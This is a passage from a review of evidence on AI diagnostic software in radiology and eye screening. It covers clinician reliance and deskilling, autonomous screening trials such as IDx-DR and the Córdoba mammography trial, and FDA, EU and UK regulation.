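Results for breast imaging are mixed. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists when they used deep learning. A reader study described by RSNA found that 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms were more accurate overall with AI, but it found no clear difference in sensitivity or specificity. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists'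 cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. AI may therefore be most useful in hospitals without a specialist, even if weaker readers do not benefit more in every task.

### What happens over years of use

Experiments last hours or weeks, but hospitals use these products for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans as one US health system introduced a CNN for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the network in 97 per cent of cases when it found no clot and 84 per cent when it reported one.

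The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the network reported in the first year and 12 per cent in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the network was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. The researchers cannot tell these explanations apart because they compared the network with the radiologists' own reports, not with an independent diagnosis. Patient deaths stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring but would not reveal a small increase in missed clots.

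Some radiologists still rejected about half of the clots the network reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. A hospital that relies on a radiologist to check the network therefore gets very different checks depending on who is on duty.

### Can clinicians lose the skill to check?

Clinicians who rely on software may become worse at finding disease without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. Doctors there had begun to use software that points out possible growths on the live video. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the software, before and after its introduction.

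The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. In an analysis that also included the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were about 31 per cent lower after the doctors were exposed to AI.

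Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted in Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats it as a signal that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as unmeasured differences between the patients or a change in the doctors' workload. Colonoscopy requires a doctor to steer an instrument while watching for growths, so the result may not apply to reading still images.

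Even if the loss of skill is real, patients may benefit overall while the software is running. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, similar software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The loss would matter most when the software fails or misses a growth that the doctor would once have noticed.

The Polish researchers called for studies of less experienced staff, who might be affected more. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since studied doctors with different levels of experience in a prospective trial in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

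### The legal risk of overruling

Fear of a lawsuit can discourage a clinician from rejecting a false alarm. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a positive result from the software even if they doubted it. If the patient later had a bleed, the hospital's records would show that the radiologist had dismissed the software's warning. Another radiologist said that positive results unsettle referring doctors, so a radiologist who disagrees with the software has to justify the decision.

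Under the threshold formula, if legal danger makes a doctor consider a miss twice as bad, a testing threshold of 2 per cent falls to about 1 per cent. Patients with a risk between 1 and 2 per cent would then have tests that the original threshold would not justify.

Only a few readers made these comments, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how much legal worries changed decisions. The concern is still plausible. Sánchez notes that an identifiable person is responsible for a doctor's judgement, while responsibility for software is spread among its developers, the hospital and its users. A doctor who overrules the software may therefore feel more exposed than one who follows it.

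Dratsch suggests in the RSNA release that users who feel responsible for their own decisions may be less prone to automation bias. But it is hard to make clinicians feel equally responsible for accepting a wrong result and for rejecting a correct one.

### Which safeguards have been tested?

Telling second readers that an opinion comes from software has some of the most direct support, because Sossavi and colleagues randomly assigned whether readers were told. Readers corrected the software in 19.1 per cent of readings when they knew the source and in 13.6 per cent when they did not. But seven of the 13 dismissals of cancer occurred when readers knew the source, so disclosure did not prevent that error.

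The evidence that telling clinicians the software's error rates helps them catch its errors is weaker. All the second readers in that study received figures on the software's accuracy and a summary of its common failures, so there was no comparison group to show whether this information helped.

Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before they open the software's output. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MASAI radiologists worked this way, reading each mammogram first without the software's marks and then with them. MASAI did not compare this order with showing the marks from the start, so it does not show whether the order contributed to its good results.

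Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten trainee radiologists to rate 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, the trainees saw the images again with the software's output and their own first ratings. They changed only 9.7 per cent of the ratings, but their sensitivity for findings that two experts considered suspicious rose from 72.0 to 82.3 per cent. The trainees used the advice even after committing to an opinion, though some of the improvement could have come from looking twice. The experts' ratings were not confirmed by biopsy.

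Another common proposal is to show clinicians the software's confidence, but Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities and still did not improve on average. Since uncertain output did harm in that experiment, hospitals could test showing only confident results. Clinicians would still see confident mistakes, such as the abnormality that the network in the radiographer study missed with a stated confidence of 99.3 per cent.

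Heat maps may even reduce diagnostic accuracy. When Rainey and colleagues added them to X-rays that showed an abnormality, the participants' accuracy fell from 66 to 58 per cent. It rose to 72 per cent once they also saw the network's diagnosis and confidence. The network was often wrong, so a better one might produce more helpful maps.

Training has not solved the problem so far. The radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues had an introduction to the system and saw examples of its predictions, but its large errors still misled them. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice, although that trial used a language model rather than an image classifier.

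Makers can also reduce the number of errors clinicians need to catch. Taib and colleagues suggest that makers prioritize avoiding missed cancers, since readers often dismiss false marks. Lowering the network's threshold for marking a finding would reduce missed cancers but produce more marks. Readers in their study took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. A reader who sees many false marks may also be more likely to dismiss a correct one.

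A hospital can find out how its staff respond to the software by recording every disagreement with it, as Pesapane advises, and checking later who was right. This would reveal correct warnings that clinicians dismissed. To find errors they accepted, the hospital would also need to re-examine a sample of the cases where clinicians and the software agreed.

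## When may a result be issued without a clinician reading the image?

The best-supported use is testing for a single disease with software that rejects poor images and sends every patient with a positive result to a specialist. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness, is one example. In breast screening, a Spanish trial suggests that software could clear nearly two-thirds of mammograms but would miss a few cancers. The case for chest X-rays is weaker because few studies have tested the software on new patients.

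Some systems give every patient with adequate images a positive or negative result. Rule-out systems issue only negative results, for images that score below a low threshold. They leave the rest to clinicians, so they can avoid deciding borderline cases. With either type, a clinician normally follows up the patients who aren't cleared, so false negatives are the errors most likely to go unnoticed. Hospitals therefore need to know both the system's sensitivity and the share of cleared patients who have the disease.

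### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a product called IDx-DR at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff led the company that makes it. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. After four hours of training, existing staff took two photographs of each eye. CNNs looked for signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and a different type of detector looked for tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another algorithm combined the results.

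The reference standard was stricter than one based on the software's own photographs. Certified photographers took three-dimensional images covering more than twice as much of the retina and scanned its thickness. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin then graded the images. Patients counted as positive if they had macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) or more than mild retinopathy.

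| | More than mild disease (198) | No or mild disease (621) |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and specificity was 90.7 per cent. Both exceeded their targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent, although the interval for sensitivity extends below its target. An almost identical system had reached 97 per cent sensitivity in the laboratory, where experts graded the same photographs that the software analysed.

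Of the 581 people with a negative result, 25 (4 per cent) had the disease. The retinopathy the software missed was at the mildest grade that counted as positive. The software flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but missed three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula.

The software rejected the images of 33 of the 852 people the reading centre had graded, and ten of those 33 had the disease. The reading centre could not fully grade the images of another 40 people. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

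IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87 per cent is best compared with the eye examinations patients would otherwise have, which are often imperfect. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that it allowed to work without a clinician's interpretation.

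### Patients who get no result

In routine use, IDx-DR has often failed to produce a result. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, studied 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not obtain images for 92 of them, and the software rejected the images of another 228, so only 63 per cent received a diagnosis.

The German staff did not use eye drops to widen the pupils, and they could not retake images the software rejected. In the original trial, staff could retake images, and 24 per cent of participants needed drops. A clinic that allowed both would probably get results for more patients than the German hospital did.

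Patients with severe retinopathy were more likely to go without a result. Staff failed to obtain images for 37 per cent of those with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5 per cent of all patients. Treating "no result" as "no disease" would therefore miss many of the people who most need treatment. Among patients who did get a diagnosis, the software rated the disease less severe than an ophthalmologist did in 4.8 per cent and more severe in 41 per cent.

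Other studies found few missed cases among patients with usable images. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, two retina specialists agreed with all 795 of the software's "no retinopathy" results. They judged the same photographs as the software, so they could not have seen disease outside the frame. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports that IDx-DR found 141 of 142 patients who needed referral but also flagged 191 of the 616 who did not, a much higher rate of false alarms than in the original trial.

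### Google's system in Thailand and India

Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses sent photographs to specialists elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle produce a result in ten minutes.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the software. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the software ran on remote servers.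 One nurse said a clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a later study, measured the system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for the retina specialists who checked the images. Specificity was about 95 per cent for both. Because specialists checked every image as a safety measure, the study did not test what happens when nobody checks them.

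The sites referred 31.5 per cent of patients because of retinopathy, macular oedema, poor images or poor eyesight. Thailand aimed to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes each year. At that referral rate, about 850,000 people a year would need an appointment, or more than 4,000 for each retina specialist. Reading images faster would not be enough without more capacity to examine the people referred.

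The same system has since screened more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which US ophthalmologists graded about 400 randomly chosen images each quarter. The software rated four of the 146 patients in the sample with severe or proliferative retinopathy as moderate, but a moderate rating was enough for referral, so the programme referred all 146. It failed to refer 3.7 per cent of the wider group with sight-threatening disease, and all the patients it missed had macular oedema. The audit left out images on which the graders could not agree, so it probably overstates accuracy on difficult cases.

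Poor images remained a problem. The software rejected 20.9 per cent, while the human graders rejected 13.1 per cent. Among patients over 60, the software rejected about a third.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which radiologists leave most mammograms unread. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports on this trial, which included 31,301 women who attended routine screening. The Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, examinations scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Two radiologists also read every examination without AI, as usual. The counts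 below come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations left unread | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy reduced reading by 63.6 per cent and found 15.2 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 6.6 to 24.4). Recalls rose by 14.8 per cent (9.0 to 20.6), so the strategy failed the trial's non-inferiority test, which allowed a rise of at most 5 per cent.

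The extra recalls may be acceptable. The published figures imply about 190 more false alarms for 30 more cancers, or roughly six for each extra cancer, far fewer than the 49 to 162 discussed earlier. But detection of carcinoma in situ, which may never become invasive, rose by 35 per cent and that of invasive cancer by only 10 per cent, so overdiagnosis could account for some of the gain. The local recall rule may also have contributed. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, the Córdoba programme recalls a woman if either radiologist wants to, without discussing disagreements.

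Leaving mammograms unread did not produce the gain in cancers found. The two strategies together found 252 cancers:

| How the cancer was found | Cancers |
|---|---|
| By both strategies | 174 |
| Only by radiologists using AI | 54 |
| Only by standard reading, although radiologists also read the examination with AI | 13 |
| Only by standard reading, because the AI strategy left the examination unread | 11 |

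The new strategy found 41 more cancers than standard reading among the examinations that radiologists read with AI, and 11 fewer among those that no radiologist read. A programme that used AI support for high-scoring examinations and ordinary double reading for low-scoring ones would have found 239 cancers, but would not have reduced the reading workload.

The software missed one cancer per 1,800 unread examinations overall, but the rate was higher for tomosynthesis (about one per 1,000) than for standard mammograms (one per 5,400). Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. The software may be worse at reading tomosynthesis, or radiologists may be better at reading it and so reveal more of the software's misses. With only 11 cases, chance could also explain part of the difference.

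### What a paired trial cannot show about unread images

Every woman in the Córdoba trial had a standard double reading by radiologists. This protected the women, but it limits what the trial can show about cancers in images that no radiologist reads.

As in other paired studies, a cancer that both strategies missed would be found only later. The 11 lost cancers therefore measure the harm compared with double reading, not the total number of cancers among the 19,917 women.

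The trial also cannot show what would have happened to those 11 women if no radiologist had looked. Standard reading led to their diagnosis, so their cancers could no longer become interval cancers. Some might have caused symptoms within months, and others might have stayed small until the next screen two years later. The same uncertainty applies to the 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found. To learn whether unread mammograms lead to more interval cancers, researchers would have to randomly assign women to a strategy that actually leaves them unread.

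### Normal chest X-rays

A system that clears normal chest X-rays has the hardest task of the three, because it must rule out every important abnormality, not just one disease. Oxipit's ChestLink was the first product to receive European approval to report normal chest X-rays on its own, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

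Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including 1 of the 617 critical ones. It cleared only 28 per cent of the normal X-rays, or about 8 per cent of the total. Among outpatients, it cleared 11.6 per cent of all X-rays, according to an RSNA press release.

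A second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024), tested three settings of another commercial product on chest X-rays from 1,961 patients. The numbers of missed X-rays and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Sensitivity | Abnormal X-rays cleared (of 1,231) | Normal X-rays cleared (of 730) | Share of all X-rays cleared |
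|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 179 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 12 | 344 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 25 | 385 | 21% |

Lowering sensitivity from 99.9 to 99 per cent clears 15 more normal X-rays for each additional miss. Lowering it further to 98 per cent is hard to justify because it clears only about three more for each additional miss.

The software's misses were more serious than the radiologists', so comparing sensitivity alone makes its loosest setting look safer than it is. The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent. With the software set to about the same sensitivity, it made critical misses in 2.2 per cent of cases, compared with 1.1 per cent for radiologists, HCPLive reports. Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists taking the patient's situation into account. A radiologist may leave out a harmless finding but is less likely to overlook one that explains the symptoms.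 Software that replaces a radiologist therefore needs a higher sensitivity to be equally safe.

The same system can also look much safer in one population than in another. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, including the first Danish one, and calculated many of the counts from published accuracy figures.

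| Population | Abnormal X-rays missed | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospital patients | 10 of 1,100 | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 749 of 19,632 | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| Patients at several sites in India | 1,011 of 3,033 | 33% | 0.1% |

The system used in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but 99.9 per cent of those it cleared were normal because abnormalities were rare. In the Danish hospitals, the software missed fewer than 1 in 100 abnormal X-rays, but about 1 in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal. A maker can make a weak system look strong by reporting only the share of abnormal X-rays it missed or only the share of cleared X-rays that were normal.

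Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, but only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective, and the larger, from Moscow, is also by Vasilev. The review lists no false alarms among its 260,058 flagged X-rays, which is too good to accept without an independent check.

### What is gained and lost without a reader

Issuing a result without a clinician reading the image is most beneficial where patients would otherwise wait a long time or not be examined. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100 per cent. In the UK, an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to Nash and colleagues. Such delays could do more harm than a small number of missed diagnoses.

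Screening more people helps only if those with positive results get care. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes a US study in which the follow-up rate was 35.5 per cent with IDx-DR and 12 per cent without it. The groups were not randomised, and most patients did not attend follow-up even with IDx-DR.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes need treatment or closer monitoring. If half of them see an ophthalmologist who detects 73 per cent of cases, 73 people are diagnosed. If software with 87 per cent sensitivity tests everyone, it flags 174 of the 200, but at a follow-up rate of 35.5 per cent, about 62 of those reach a specialist. The software does better once follow-up exceeds 42 per cent. Even at 35.5 per cent, it would do better if the ophthalmologist detected only a third of cases, as in two of the studies that Abràmoff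 and colleagues cite.

When no clinician reads the image, findings outside the software's task can also be missed. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It was not designed to detect this sign, but an ophthalmologist might have noticed it. This matters mainly for patients who would otherwise have seen a specialist.

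Nash and colleagues warn that reading a queue without normal X-rays would tire radiologists more, could shift their sense of what is normal, and would give trainees less practice. They also note that no established framework settles who is responsible for an autonomous system's mistake. IDx-DR's maker accepts contractual liability, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. UK rules still require a person to sign each report, so hospitals there cannot legally use autonomous reporting. Patients may also be reluctant. In a Royal College of Radiologists survey, 80 per cent of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5 per cent supported autonomous use.

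### Conditions for leaving the reader out

Retinopathy screening works without a clinician reading the image partly because its question is narrow. A negative result means "no more than mild diabetic retinopathy", and the patient can be told exactly that. "Normal chest X-ray" has no agreed definition, and a correct report of one can still mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Software that receives only the image can't recommend that scan on the basis of the patient's history, as a radiologist who reads the referral can.

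The system must also detect images it cannot assess reliably. IDx-DR and Google's system reject many images, which is inconvenient but safe if the patient then sees a clinician. A more permissive check can be dangerous. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study from India, human graders considered 50 of 686 eye images unusable, but the software rejected only four images in total. The software detected 78.9 per cent of referable retinopathy and just 26.5 per cent of macular oedema. The study does not show how many cases were missed because of poor images.

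Each output needs a defined next step. In retinopathy screening, patients with positive results or unusable images see a specialist, and those with negative results return after a year. If the software misses a cancer in breast screening, there is another chance to find it at the next round, but a hospital patient whose chest X-ray is wrongly cleared may have no further X-ray planned. This is a good reason to start with routine screening and to be more cautious with patients who have symptoms.

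Finally, someone has to keep checking the cleared images, because clinicians no longer see the errors in their daily work. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample. The sample has to be large when errors are rare. Readers would need to check about 3,000 cleared images without finding a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong. At the rate seen in Córdoba, an audit of 200 unread mammograms a month would find only about one missed cancer a year.

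## What do regulators require before and after a system is sold?

Before a system is sold, regulators require evidence that it is accurate enough for its stated use, but they rarely require a trial in patients. After it is sold, they rely mainly on manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians to report faults. Reporting works fairly well for software crashes but poorly for missed diagnoses, which may take years to discover and are hard to trace to the software.

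### Three routes to the US market

The FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. The route to market depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

| Route | Used for | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low- or moderate-risk devices similar to an existing one | "Substantial equivalence" to the existing device, called the predicate |
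| De Novo | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | The same assurance, normally with clinical studies of the device itself |

A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as the predicate and any new technology raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The predicate does not have to use AI, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Small losses can add up through this route. If each product may be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, five clearances in a row could lower sensitivity by ten points.

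IDx-DR, the autonomous retinopathy system, took the De Novo route. A De Novo decision creates a new category of device with its own "special controls", such as particular tests or warnings. Later products of the same kind can use 510(k).

Nearly all AI devices go through 510(k). The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2025) reported on a study of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. Of these, 877 had taken the 510(k) route, 22 had taken the De Novo route, and four had taken neither.

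*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that a 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people. The exact number of devices that had no such testing is unknown because the public records are incomplete. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices it covers, authorised up to December 2025, to a registered prospective trial (2.5 per cent), and three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. In radiology, the share with a registered trial was 0.3 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

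These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat, because a maker can test a product prospectively without registering the trial. But some of the 34 trials may have started only after clearance.

Many devices had some clinical testing, often on stored images. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a clinical performance study on record for 505 of the 903 devices. Another 218 had no such study, and the information was missing for 180. The public summaries also omit much of what a hospital would need to know. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found no study design reported for 323 and no demographic information for 660.

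### What the FDA asks makers to submit

The FDA set out more detailed expectations for AI devices in the January 2025 guidance cited above, which is still a draft. The agency placed it on a second-tier list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but has since made finalising it a top priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will not bind manufacturers, who may use another approach if it complies with the law.

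In the draft, the FDA warns that a network can learn to recognise a scanner, or a ruler next to a melanoma, and that a test set with the same flaw will not reveal it. Test images should therefore generally come from different sites than the training images, and developers should not have access to the test images. The agency suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites. Makers should also describe how they established the correct diagnoses, how uncertain these are and how often the clinicians who made them disagreed.

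The FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance figure, and generally does not accept a main analysis that ignores this uncertainty. Suppose the target for sensitivity is 85 per cent. If a system finds 90 of 100 cancers, its sensitivity is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 83 to 94 per cent, so the result does not show that the system meets the target. A system that finds 360 of 400 has the same sensitivity, but its interval of about 87 to 93 per cent lies entirely above the target.

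The FDA says makers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, type of disease, hospital and equipment. These results could reveal that a network misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, provided the maker has recorded which patients had one. But the groups need to be large enough for a statistical test only if the maker claims something specific about them. Otherwise the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers", so a summary can include a subgroup result that is too imprecise to rule out a serious gap in performance.

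Software that rejects some images as poor can look more accurate than it is, because some of the rejected images may be good pictures of difficult cases. The FDA recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected case as an error. If a skin app rejects ten of 100 melanomas and finds 81 of the other 90, its sensitivity is 90 per cent on the images it accepts and 81 per cent in the worst case.

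When software assists a clinician, the main evidence is usually a reader study. The FDA warns that heat maps and similar explanations can significantly mislead users, and asks makers to test these explanations with the intended users.

The product's labelling should explain what the output means, how automated the product is, what data the maker used and how well it performs at each available threshold. It should also list known limitations, such as training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of the disease. A hospital could use this to judge whether its patients and scanners resemble those in the tests.

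### Retraining a network after clearance

A manufacturer must normally file a new submission with the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement discourages retraining, which can change every weight in a network. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which updates guidance first finalised in December 2024, describes three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

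One example in the FDA's guidance is a network that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The 2024 edition describes it in detail, and the 2025 edition keeps the same scenarios. The maker plans to raise sensitivity by retraining on new images and to make the software work with more X-ray machines. If the retrained network reaches the sensitivity stated in the plan and performs equally well on the new machines, the maker can release it without a new submission.

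If the maker also trains the network to detect a collapsed lung, this requires a new submission even if the new function is as accurate as the old one, because the plan did not include it. Another example, about ventilator settings, also requires a new submission because the maker tests a planned change against a different reference standard from the one in the plan.

The plan must keep the product within its intended use. A skin-lesion product for clinicians could be extended to more smartphones if their cameras meet the stated specifications, but it could not be turned into an app for patients. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that makers should check that an update does not worsen other aspects of performance, tell users what has changed, and define when they will return to the previous version.

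These plans make it easier to fix a network that performs badly on a new scanner. They also let a hospital's software change several times without another FDA review, and the hospital has to recheck its threshold and calibration after each change.

### European Union: certification and human oversight

The Medical Device Regulation, one of two laws that apply in the European Union, has covered new products since 2021. It puts software that informs diagnosis in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main classes, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For class IIa and above, an independent certification company called a notified body must assess the product before the maker can apply the CE mark and sell it.

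The maker must show that the output is linked to the disease, that the software processes images correctly and that it performs well in its intended patients. The regulation does not require a randomised trial, and data on stored images may be enough. After sale, the maker must keep collecting clinical data and update its evaluation. Some older products can stay on the market until the end of 2028 under certificates from the previous, less demanding rules. Makers must publish a summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices, so hospitals often know less about a European product than about an American one.

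The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Makers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for biases, keep automatic logs, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions.

Article 14 requires makers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

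- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Article 14 requires human oversight to match the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, so it does not by itself require a clinician to read every image. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

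The article also sets no minimum for how many of the software's errors clinicians must catch. A maker could warn users about automation bias, provide a button to reject the result and argue that it has complied. The experienced British readers described earlier could also overrule the software, yet they found fewer of the cancers it missed than when they worked without it. A reader study that includes cancers the software missed would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a warning in the manual.

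None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The later date applies to diagnostic software, even if it is sold without hardware, because medical devices fall under the product rules and "standalone" refers to a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment. The duties were originally due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies need to turn the legal duties into working procedures were not ready.

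The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a new mechanism for limiting AI Act requirements that overlap with other product laws, including those on medical devices. The European Commission has separately proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. AI medical devices would still count as high-risk under the amendment, but it is uncertain how much of Article 14 will apply to them directly in 2028.

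### United Kingdom: permission to sell and permission to screen

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which devices companies can sell in Great Britain. It works under regulations from 2002, which are based on European directives that the EU has since replaced. Some diagnostic software can still fall into the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts products with a European CE mark, so many systems enter the market based on a European assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

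Since June 2025, Great Britain has had stricter rules for medical devices after they are sold. Manufacturers must actively collect data on how their devices perform, and must report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning about them.

Being legal to sell does not qualify a product for use in a national screening programme. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, separately assesses the programme as a whole. It considers whether the benefits to the people screened outweigh harms such as false alarms and overdiagnosis, whether there is good evidence from trials, and whether the cost is reasonable. The MHRA's assessment is narrower, and a device that performs as its maker claims can still do more harm than good when a million healthy people are tested.

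A 2021 *BMJ* review, which the committee commissioned, shows how much the two tests can differ. In the three large studies that compared AI with radiologists' original decisions, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists together. Those systems are now old, and the Swedish and German results are much better. The EDITH trial should provide evidence from British screening centres.

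### Reporting standards, and whether calibration is required

Reporting standards are checklists for researchers who publish studies. Journals may require them, but they are not law. Three of these standards cover successive stages of testing.

| Standard | Type of study | Examples of what researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Where images and labels came from, how the data were divided, and any checks for bias between groups |
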